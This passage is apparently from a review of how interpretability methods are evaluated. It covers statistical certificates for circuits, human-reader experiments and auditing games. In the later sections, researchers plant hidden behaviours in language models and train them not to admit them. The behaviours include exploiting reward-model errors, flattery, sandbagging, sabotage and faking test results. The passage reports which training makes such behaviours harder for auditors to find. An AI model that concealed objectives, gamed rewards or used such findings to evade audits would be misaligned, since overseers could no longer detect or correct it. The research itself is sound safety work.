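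The calculation assumes that the researcher drew the tests independently and at random from the inputs and interventions the claim is about. If all 100 prompts had two names, the interval wouldn't apply to prompts with three. The interval also covers only the success rate, and a different algorithm might succeed just as often.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, asks researchers to state which inputs and interventions they are sampling from, and gives intervals for the average of any score between 0 and 1. For n samples, the simplest interval has a half-width of √(ln(2/δ)/2n), where δ is the accepted probability of error. With δ = 0.05 and n = 100, this is about 14 percentage points. The interval is wider than the Wilson interval because it assumes nothing further about how the scores are distributed.

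For both intervals, the researcher must choose the number of tests in advance. Researchers often look at the results as they arrive and stop when the score seems good enough, which makes an ordinary interval too optimistic. Asiaee therefore also provides intervals that remain valid however often someone checks. The simplest has a half-width of about 26 points after 100 tests. A more complex version adapts to how much the scores vary, and in his experiments it often needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests to establish the same claim. Researchers who choose the best of several circuits need a further correction, such as dividing δ by the number of circuits they tried.

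One of Asiaee's experiments shows how much the choice of interventions matters. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, he cut one layer from 512 units to 256. He then swapped some of the remaining units' values between images in both the original network and the smaller one. The two networks gave the same answer in 99.0% of cases when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

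Asiaee also tested circuits for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 by running a corrupted prompt and restoring the circuit's activations from the clean one. A circuit of 3 attention heads recovered an average of 96.4% of the original difference between the two names' scores, and a circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2%. The smaller circuit met a standard of at least 95% recovery after 840 tests, and the larger one after 357. He acknowledges that such a certificate concerns the size of a measured effect, not whether the circuit captures the model's actual mechanism.

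## Experiments with human readers

Experiments with human readers test the conclusions people draw from a map, whereas repeated runs and confidence intervals test only the map itself. Researchers show people a map, ask them questions about the network and compare their replies with known answers. The most useful result is uplift, the gain in accuracy over people who answer the same questions without the map. The best-controlled experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and concern single units in image networks, so they are only indirect evidence about readers of SAE features or attribution graphs.

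### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

A unit in an image network is a channel that responds to a certain pattern anywhere in the image. Researchers study a unit by collecting the photographs that activate it most, or by feature visualisation, in which a program starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. Many researchers believed that these artificial pictures isolate what causes a unit to respond. Photographs seem less precise because, for example, a dog's eyes nearly always appear with its face, so a reader can't tell which one activates the unit.

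Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well feature visualisations and photographs help people predict what activates a unit. Participants saw nine reference images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly. Ten people familiar with image networks chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualisations and 92% of the time with photographs. Without reference images, they were correct close to 50% of the time, as expected from guessing.

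Participants who guess are right half the time, so an accuracy of 82% overstates how often they know the answer. If they either know the answer or guess, 82% accuracy means they know it 64% of the time, and 92% accuracy means they know it 84% of the time.

A second experiment tested 10 experts and 13 people with no special knowledge. Given the same number of reference images, participants were 91% accurate with photographs and 72% accurate with visualisations. The experts did not do significantly better than the others. Participants were also not significantly more accurate on units that researchers had picked because their visualisations looked clear.

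Borowski and colleagues designed the task to get the best possible performance by taking the two new photographs from opposite extremes of the unit's activations. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what readers would achieve on ordinary images.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

People can match similar photographs without knowing what causes a unit to respond. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore asked participants to predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, one with a plain square placed where it lowered the activation most and the other with the square where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

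The main comparison used five groups of 50 online workers. Four groups saw different reference images: feature visualisations, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The fifth group saw none. Accuracy was 67% with visualisations, 66% to 67% with the other reference images, and 60% with none. The four groups with reference images all did significantly better than the fifth, but did not differ significantly from one another. Two of the researchers also did the task, and were only 1 to 6 points more accurate than the workers.

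The 67% accuracy is 17 points above guessing but only 7 points above the group without reference images. General knowledge about photographs explains the other 10 points. Someone who always chose the copy with the main object less covered would have been right 63% of the time without knowing anything about the unit.

Visualisations raised accuracy from about 50% to 82% when people had to recognise a strongly activating photograph, but only from 60% to 67% when they had to predict the effect of an intervention. The smaller gain fits the distinction between association and intervention, but the second task was also harder in other ways. Participants had to compare two copies of the same photograph, each partly covered by a square, and a square of fixed size could not always cover the part that mattered. They also tended to do better when the two squares differed more in their effect on the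 activation.

Zimmermann and colleagues also used online workers to repeat the main comparison from the earlier study. Photographs again helped people more than visualisations did in recognising which image activates a unit, so that result does not depend on the small laboratory sample.

### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

Larger networks might be easier to read because they have more room to give each concept its own unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using the recognition task with nine networks and more than 1,900 online participants. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and some had learned from about 1 million images and others from 400 million.

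People were about 80% accurate on every network when the reference images were photographs, and less accurate when they were visualisations. Units were no easier to read in larger networks or in networks trained on more data. People did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the comparison.

The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks. They kept the same reference images but took the new photographs from less extreme points in the unit's range, starting at the 99th percentile of its activations. At that percentile, accuracy fell sharply with reference photographs and almost to chance with visualisations. Accuracy with reference photographs fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

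Participants had evidently learned what activates a unit most strongly, but much less about how it behaves otherwise. A unit that was easy to interpret at its extremes was not reliably easy to interpret in the harder versions of the task. Labels for language-model features could have the same problem, since people and labelling programs usually base them on the texts that activate a feature most strongly. These labels may not fit the many texts that activate the feature only moderately.

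### Noticing a faulty model

A reader who can predict a unit's activation may still not notice that the whole model is faulty. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the model's answers and heat maps of the pixels that influenced those answers. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

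People rejected a model trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, but mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong. The heat maps mattered more for a model that had learned to rely on the background instead of the animal. With two of the three types of heat map, its median rating was 2, compared with 4 for a sound model. With the third type, both models had a median rating of 3. Most people noticed that the faulty model's heat maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it.

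Everyone in this study saw heat maps, so it could not measure how much the maps helped. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) added a control group that saw only the model's predictions. About half of its 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The faulty model relied on a spurious cue, meaning something irrelevant that happened to go with one answer in the training data. The researchers told only one of two groups of participants about possible spurious cues.

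Each participant saw a heat map, a list of the training images that had most influenced the prediction, a TCAV explanation, or no explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a model's answer depends on a concept the user has chosen, which it represents as a direction in activation space. It is the only one of the three methods that links internal activity to a named concept, so it is the only interpretability map in the strict sense. The table gives the median recommendation on the same five-point scale.

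| What people saw | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective when people had not been told about spurious cues, and that only TCAV was effective when they had. The first conclusion seems slightly too harsh. Among people who had not been told, heat maps and TCAV lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4, so they gave some warning. But 3 is the midpoint of the scale, and a median doesn't show how many people rejected the model. The lists of training images lowered both models' ratings equally, which suggests that they made people more doubtful in general rather than helping them detect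 the fault.

Another disadvantage of TCAV is that someone must suspect the cue and choose it as a concept to test. When the researchers compared a sound model with a faulty one using only medically relevant concepts, the TCAV results did not reveal the fault.

Heat maps can also raise false alarms. In tests without human participants, they often highlighted a hospital tag on an X-ray even when the model did not rely on it. A reader who trusted the heat map would reject a sound model, so a study that shows people only faulty models would miss this error.

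*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious cues. It proposes a score for how well an explanation method can reveal them. A high score could show that the explanations contain the information needed to detect a cue, but a reader might still overlook it.

### Text models and a neuron with changing meanings

Experiments on text gave similarly mixed results. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. They compared five methods on text and on tables of data, and found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME, which uses a simpler model to approximate the original near a given input, helped with tables. A model that explains its answers by comparing inputs with typical examples helped people predict how changing the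 input would change its answer. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied how people interpret individual neurons. They gave BERT a large collection of sentences, chose a neuron in its last layer and read the sentences that activated that neuron most. These sentences seemed to share a clear pattern, but when they used a different collection, the same neuron seemed to represent something else.

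They trace this illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrow range of possible sentences that any ordinary collection covers. Suppose, for example, that a neuron's activation is the sum of two scores for how much a sentence is about dates and how much it is about songs. The top sentences will all be about dates in a collection of history articles, and probably about songs in a collection of music reviews. Readers of either collection would see a consistent pattern and choose a label that describes only half of what the neuron responds to.

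Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. Researchers designed SAEs partly to separate concepts that share a neuron, so the illusion may be less common with SAE features. But a feature's label still depends on the texts the labeller happened to read.

### The SAEfarer pilot

A small pilot study shows some of the practical difficulties of reading SAE features. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for exploring models that sort texts into categories. It can list, for example, the features most often active when a model mistakes a technology article for a business article.

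Five PhD students researching interpretability or explainability tried the tool in individual two-hour video calls. After a tutorial and some practice questions, each spent 30 minutes exploring a model that sorts news articles into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) had 6,144 features, with 8 active per token. The students then filled in a usability questionnaire and answered interview questions. On average, they rated the tool's usability 79 out of 100, which counts as "good".

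Kerrigan and colleagues checked during practice that the students could use the tool and read its charts, but they did not score the students' conclusions about the news model or include a control group. These omissions aren't flaws, because the pilot was meant to find out how to improve the tool, but a usability score of 79 is not evidence that the students understood the model.

SAEfarer displays the token that activates a feature most strongly, along with a few tokens on either side. In the interviews, when students copied such a snippet into the tool's test box, the feature did not always respond as it had in the original article. The model had processed the whole article, and words outside the snippet can affect the activation. Someone who labels the feature from the snippet may therefore leave out the context that made it active.

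The short snippets also made it hard to investigate errors. Some features were often active on articles the model seemed to have misclassified, but the students couldn't tell from a few words whether the model or the dataset's label was wrong. Several students asked to see the full text, and some questioned the quality of the SAEs because many features were hard to interpret or reproduce.

Examples from the tool also show why a feature's strongest activations can mislead. One feature was most active on mentions of nuclear weapons, but its weaker activations were about international conflict more generally. Another was most active on mentions of the Space Shuttle, but also weakly active on the word "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space.

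The researchers could easily have added scored questions to this pilot. The students could have read a new article and predicted whether a given feature would be active on it, and the test box would have shown whether they were right. The researchers could also have asked which category the model would choose after a feature was ablated, to find out whether the students understood that feature's role in the model's decisions. SAEfarer's rankings only show which features tend to be active when the model gives a certain answer, not how ablating a feature would affect that answer.

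Attribution graphs also depend on human interpretation. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier circuit tracing for relying on ad hoc judgements about what each feature does. Their program instead describes each feature by what activates it and how it affects the output, groups similar features, and has a language model write and score the descriptions. This could make labels depend less on who wrote them, but it does not test whether people who read the finished graph reach true conclusions about the network.

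### Why confidence, satisfaction and speed are poor substitutes

It is much easier to ask people whether they found a map helpful than to check whether they were right. Confidence, satisfaction and speed can increase with accuracy. In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, people were more accurate with photographs than with visualisations, and when they answered correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

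Faster answers are not always more accurate. When Zimmermann and colleagues asked people to predict the effect of covering part of a photograph, those given reference images answered more slowly but more accurately than those without them. A fast answer may mean that the map made the question easy, or that the reader had nothing to examine. Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of an explanation also did not predict whether it helped them.

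Readers' confidence depends mostly on how clear a pattern seems, and a clear pattern can be misleading. Someone who reads the BERT neuron's top sentences from one collection sees a consistent theme and has no obvious reason to doubt it. They could label the neuron quickly, feel confident about the label and be satisfied with the method without realising that another collection would suggest a different label.

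Confidence is still worth recording alongside a scored answer, because it shows whether readers know when they might be wrong. If people are right only 60% of the time when they say they are 90% sure, the map may be making them overconfident. The Brier score combines confidence and accuracy in one number, (p − y)², where p is the probability the reader gives to a statement and y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who is 90% sure of a false statement scores 0.81, while someone who is 60% sure of it scores 0.36. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a reader who averages more than that would have done better by giving 50% for every statement.

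### A study that would measure correct conclusions

A better study of language-model maps would need questions with known answers. Auditing games, in which teams search for a behaviour deliberately trained into a model, provide such questions. A simpler option is to adapt the method of Adebayo and colleagues. Researchers could train several news classifiers, half of them to rely on a spurious cue, such as the name of a news agency that appears mostly in business articles. They would then add the name to other articles and count how often the classifier's answer changed to "business", to confirm that the training worked. In their study, Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as faulty if the cue had this effect more than 85% of the time and as sound if it did so less than 10%.

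Readers would not know about the cue in advance. For each classifier, they would estimate how likely it is to rely on something irrelevant, name the cue if they found one, and predict the classifier's answers on some altered articles. Half of the classifiers would be sound, to show how often readers report a fault that isn't there.

The researchers would assign readers at random to three groups. All three could see the classifier's predictions and try out their own texts, but their maps would differ:

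- One group would have no map.
- Another would have the real map, for example a set of labelled SAE features.
- The last would have a misleading map that looks equally convincing, for example one with the labels exchanged between features that are active about equally often.

The image-network and debugging experiments described above had no group that was given a deliberately misleading map. Without such a group, it is hard to tell whether readers benefit from a map's content or from something else, such as spending more time on the task. The table uses invented accuracies to show how three possible sets of results would differ.

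| No map | Real map | Misleading map | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 70% | 55% | Readers learn from a correct map and are not misled by a wrong one |
| 55% | 70% | 70% | The gain does not come from what the map says about the network |
| 55% | 70% | 40% | Readers believe whichever map they are given |

A study without the misleading map would find the same 15-point uplift in all three cases. The last case would be the most worrying for safety work, where nobody knows in advance whether the map is right. Measuring readers' confidence would be especially useful in that case, because if they were just as confident with the misleading map as with the real one, their confidence would not help them detect a wrong map.

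Such a study would also need about 160 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 55% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise from 60% to 67%, like the one with feature visualisations, it would need about 740. The real numbers would be higher because answers from the same person, or about the same classifier, are not fully independent.

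## Auditing experiments with planted behaviours

In an auditing game, researchers train a behaviour into a model, train the model not to admit it, and ask investigators to work out what the behaviour is. They give the investigators different tools and count how many name the right behaviour.

Researchers who plant a behaviour know what the model does, but not how the network does it. An auditing game can therefore show that an investigator reached a true conclusion about the behaviour without testing whether the map was faithful. For example, a wrongly labelled feature could suggest the right topic by luck, and the investigator could then find the behaviour by asking the model about that topic.

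### A hidden objective and four human teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) played such a game with four human teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The planted objective concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. Reward models make systematic errors, so a chatbot can earn high scores for things that people don't want. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which chatbots add chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. The model in the game had learned to exploit such errors and not to disclose this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a copy, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so that other researchers could test their tools on it.

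Three of the four teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified it by inspecting which SAE features were active. This is good evidence that SAE features can lead people to a true conclusion about a model. It doesn't measure how much the SAEs helped, because the teams also had other techniques, and four teams are too few to compare tools.

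Access to training data makes it even harder to isolate what the features contributed. Sheshadri and colleagues credit this game with the idea of planting a behaviour by training on documents that describe it. Someone who can search those documents may find the behaviour stated outright and then need the features only to confirm it.

### Automated investigators

A human team can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows which behaviour was planted. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) therefore replaced the teams with agents, which are language models that can use tools and carry out many steps on their own. The investigator agent could chat with the model being audited, analyse training data and use interpretability tools.

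A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Part of this gain would come from the extra attempts alone. If attempts were independent, four would include at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), although someone would still have to recognise the right finding among the wrong ones.

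Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to winning the game. But the researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the agents may succeed less often in a new one. The agents also failed in ways that people wouldn't, for instance by losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a person as much.

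### AuditBench

One planted objective can't show whether a tool works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. These include always flattering the user, preferring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in total. They planted the behaviour using either documents that describe it or chat transcripts that demonstrate it, and used either a weaker or a stronger form of training against admitting it.

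The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each attempt, it investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then submitted ten guesses. Another language model counted the attempt as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. In the basic configuration, the investigator could only chat with the model it was auditing. Twelve other configurations each added one tool. The investigator made 16 attempts per model in each configuration, or 896 in total.

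Seven of the added tools were black-box, meaning they used only the model's text. Three of them sampled text in ways that an ordinary chat doesn't allow: text completion, user sampling and prefilling. Each of these also had a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model wrote a varied batch of 20 or 100 inputs and returned all the results. The seventh tool, Petri, gave the agent summaries of test conversations that an automated program had already held with the model.

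The other five were interpretability tools:

- SAE features: a list of the labelled features most active on 50 fixed prompts.
- Activation oracles: language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.
- The logit lens: a method that reads an activation from the middle of the network as if it were the final one, which gives a list of likely next words.
- Two kinds of steering: one along a direction for honesty, the other along a direction for confessing.

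The SAE list is the most similar of these to the maps in earlier experiments. Steering changes what the model writes, and the agent then has to interpret the text.

| What the agent had | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three sampling tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
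| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The best black-box tools clearly beat everything else, but most of their advantage seems to come from the scaffolding, since the same tools without it did no better than chat. The comparison with interpretability tools therefore reflects more than the difference between a model's text and its activations. A scaffolded tool could produce new examples for each hypothesis, whereas the SAE tool returned the same list every time, so the agent couldn't check which features its own prompts activated.

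The SAE was also trained on the original Llama, and its labels were written for that model. Training the model to show a new behaviour may have changed what some features respond to, and the SAE may have no feature for a behaviour the original model lacked. The weak SAE results in AuditBench are therefore more direct evidence about SAEs reused in this way than about SAEs trained on the model under investigation.

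### Easier and harder targets

The interpretability tools' effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The table averages over all five tools.

| Behaviour planted through | Training against admitting it | Success with interpretability tools, compared with chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| Chat transcripts | Weaker | About 34% for both |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
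| Chat transcripts | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

The models in the top row were also the easiest to audit, with an average success rate of 51.3% across all tools. Those in the bottom row were the hardest, at 22.2%. On these hardest models, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. For behaviours planted through documents, scaffolded text completion found 86.6% with the weaker training and 82.6% with the stronger, but it too lost most of its advantage on the hardest models.

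The five tools differed widely, which their average does not show. Honesty steering was 13.2 points worse than chat overall, which lowered the five-tool average by about 2.6 points. If it performed similarly on the harder models, it accounts for most of the 3.5- and 3.8-point losses there, and the other four tools did about as well as chat on average. On the easiest models, honesty steering was 11 points worse than chat, so the other four must have averaged about 51%, or 11 points better than chat. Activation oracles and confession steering each beat chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours, while SAE features and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

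SAE features were at their best on a model trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation whenever someone mentioned specific legislation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with SAE features, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two scaffolded tools.

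However, Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned the tools on 12 models, including this one. Those 12 include 6 of the 14 models in the table's top row and none of the models with the stronger training. Some of the apparent advantage on easier targets may therefore come from tuning, and the eight successes with SAE features are weaker evidence than they would be on a model not used for tuning.

Another planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. No interpretability tool, including SAE features, helped the agent find this. Scaffolded user sampling found it in 15 of 16 attempts on one of the two versions with weaker training and in 14 of 16 on the other.

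### Accurate evidence and wrong conclusions

An agent can fail because its tool gave it no useful evidence, or because it made poor use of good evidence. To tell these apart, Sheshadri and colleagues tested the tools without an agent investigating. In one test, a language model was given only the tool's output and made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In another, a language model that had been told the behaviour judged whether each piece of output revealed it or at least pointed to the right subject. Several tools that did well in these tests helped the agent little or not at all, a discrepancy they call the tool-to-agent gap.

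The agent never tried unscaffolded text completion in two thirds of the attempts that offered it. When a behaviour had been planted through documents and the scaffolded version reliably revealed it, the agent with the unscaffolded version succeeded only about 15% of the time. The information was available, but getting it required repeated sampling with well-chosen inputs.

In other attempts, misleading output drew the agent away from better ideas. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. Agents that read the Petri summaries asked roughly a third as many questions of their own as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model tried to preserve itself. For the model that agrees with users even when they are wrong, Petri raised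 the agent's successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 attempts. But for a model that withholds information when users might harm animals, successes fell from 60 to 37.

The agent sometimes saw relevant evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. For the model that fakes programming solutions, the SAE list included a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The label pointed to the right subject, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested whether the model faked its solutions. The agent also misread black-box evidence. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this behaviour, but the agent reported that the model was flattering the user.

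The programming example shows that an accurate map doesn't guarantee an accurate reading. Even when the label for an active feature was correct, the agent still had to work out what the model did with programming problems, and faking the answers was only one of many possibilities. A judge who already knows the planted behaviour will find such a label highly informative, so the test that uses this judge probably overstates how useful the label is to someone still searching. The test in which a model guesses from the output alone measures the evidence more fairly, though it doesn't allow follow-up questions.

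The gap also depends on who reads the list. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent might use the same list better, and the human teams in the earlier game used SAE features successfully. AuditBench doesn't include human investigators, so it can't show whether people would also have missed the programming behaviour.

### False alarms and unplanned behaviours

AuditBench rewards correct guesses without penalising wrong ones. The agent has ten guesses, and every model has a planted behaviour, so always reporting a problem doesn't lower an agent's score. An auditor of a real model would need to know how often the same tools lead an agent to report a problem that isn't there.

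Two other games included sound models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage their developer and flagged neither of two sound ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour, which makes this an easier test than AuditBench. The test also included only two sound models, and a method that wrongly flags 30% of sound models would still clear both about half the time. In a trial round of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a human team cleared all three sound models but did not meet every condition for winning.

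Scoring is also difficult when a model has faults that nobody planted. In AuditBench, an agent that finds a real quirk of the original Llama gets no credit for it. The training can also add unintended faults. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many models in an early version continued past the end of their answer and invented the user's next message. This happened in about 20% of the transcripts they checked, almost all from models with the stronger training. They traced it to faulty training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

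### Traces that narrow training leaves

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished chatbot further on a narrow set of texts. A behaviour that arises on its own would come from a much broader mixture of data. If narrow training leaves unusually clear signs inside the network, interpretability tools will do better in these experiments than in a real audit.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such signs in 33 models from four kinds of experiment. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the planted behaviour. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens and translated it into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". An agent with this information and similar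 results from steering identified the general subject of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the model, and the details over 30 times better.

A likely explanation is overfitting. When every training text is about baking, the network can do better on those texts by favouring baking whatever the input. Removing the average difference made the models worse on their training texts and better on unrelated ones, which supports this explanation. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, though it sometimes also weakened the planted behaviour.

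This may help explain why interpretability tools in AuditBench helped only with behaviours planted through documents. Those models were trained on 40,000 documents about one fictional chatbot and its behaviour, while the others were trained on transcripts, half of which were ordinary conversations. But AuditBench's agents never saw a comparison with the original Llama, so the connection is uncertain. The document-trained models' text also contained more evidence of the planted behaviours, as the success of scaffolded text completion shows.

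### Different training for the same behaviour

Szablewski and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly by planting each of three harmless behaviours with seven training methods. The behaviours were believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. For each behaviour, they adjusted the methods until the models showed it about equally often, so that differences between tools' results would not simply reflect how obvious the behaviour was. They trained 61 models this way, each with about a billion parameters.

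The models still differed greatly in how easily the tools could read them, and no training method consistently produced the most readable models across behaviours and tools. The method meant to be most realistic changed the data in the original model's training instead of adding a separate training stage at the end. Models trained this way were nearly always among the least readable for activation oracles and steering.

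Copying a behaviour from one model to another also made it harder to find. The researchers trained fresh models on answers written by the models with planted behaviours. The copies showed the behaviour about as often as the originals, but activation oracles identified it in only 16.3% of cases, compared with 41.1% in the originals. This may be because the copies learned from answers in an ordinary style and were not trained on the unnatural texts used for the originals.

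Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect here, unlike in the earlier study. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the behaviour harder to find in two, easier in two, and about as hard in the other four. The researchers also tried SAEs, but left them out of the main results because they gave so little usable signal.

The best results generally required comparing the model with a copy from before the behaviour was planted. Tools did much worse without that copy, and an auditor may not have one for a real model, since a behaviour that develops gradually has no clear "before". The experiment used small models with harmless quirks, so the exact percentages are unlikely to apply to large chatbots, but it shows that a success rate from one training method can't be assumed to hold for another.

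### Realism can work in either direction

Unrealistic training doesn't always make a planted behaviour easier to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) measured how far models with planted behaviours had drifted from the original models in general knowledge, quality of conversation, style of reasoning and activations. When they re-examined 19 of the models with baking, food and submarine behaviours, the logit lens revealed more in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), which suggests that damage from training had made these behaviours harder to read.

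They then planted three medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, and choosing low doses for Asian patients. An agent investigated 163 of these models, and another language model scored the agent's answers from 1 to 5. All three interpretability tools (honesty steering, SAE features and an improved version of the logit lens) raised the scores for the racial bias, but honesty steering lowered the scores for the age bias by 0.21.

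The relationship with realism also varied. For the racial bias, the improved logit lens showed more relevant words in models that had kept more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). For the gender bias, it showed fewer in models that had kept better conversational quality (−0.40). Wang and colleagues don't claim that realism caused these differences, but the opposite correlations make it hard to correct for unrealistic training by assuming, say, that every success rate from a game is somewhat too high.

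Wang and colleagues also found that the agent did well without interpretability tools when the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias (a correlation of 0.79). A study that planted mostly such biases would therefore find little benefit even from an accurate map.

*AuditBench* recommends testing tools on many kinds of model with planted behaviours, because nobody knows which kind most resembles a future model with a real fault. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is still unclear whether improvements in finding planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. Anthropic's auditing agents have found some notable behaviours in Claude models without planted faults, but their success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many behaviours they missed.

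## Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Researchers didn't plant the mistakes that ordinary chatbots make, so they don't have known causes to compare an explanation with, but they can check what the explanation predicts. If a certain phrase in the prompt caused a mistake, the chatbot should make that mistake less often without the phrase. Anyone who can run the chatbot can test this.

### Readers with and without the explanation

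Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation helps someone predict what the model does on a changed input. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) measured this for chatbots' explanations of their own answers in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* For example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. This explanation was factually correct, and a reader would expect GPT-4 to say the same about pork belly, but it said that pork belly is not hard to find there.

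People read explanations like this one and, where an explanation implied the model's answer to a related question, predicted that answer. On yes/no questions they were right about 80% of the time. Explanations that people found more plausible did not lead to better predictions (the correlation was 0.01).

An accuracy of 80% doesn't show that the explanations helped. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so a reader who knew the right answers and assumed that the model did too might have done almost as well without any explanation. Readers did use the explanations, since accuracy fell from 83% to 38% when Chen and colleagues made the model justify the answer it had rejected. But this shows only that a bad explanation can mislead readers, not that an ordinary one improves their predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs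 the experiment in two phases to test whether people predict better after seeing the explanations.

When researchers test an interpretability tool, readers without the tool should still see the model's response and everything else that readers with it see, because readers can often guess what went wrong from the response alone.

### How CHIVE finds behaviours and tests their causes

*Would this change your answer?* measures the uplift from three interpretability tools, using behaviours that nobody planted. It introduces a program called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which works in four steps:

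1. Sample. The program gives a model several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. Screen. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. For each one, it writes a yes/no question that shows whether a given response contains the behaviour.
3. Investigate. An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways and collects 30 new responses each time. Another model answers the yes/no question for every response, which gives the effect of each edit.
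4. Verify. A judge model checks how well these experiments support the agent's explanation, and the program discards investigations with low scores.

The researchers use only the measured effects of the edits, not the agent's explanations, because many of those explanations probably leave out important causes.

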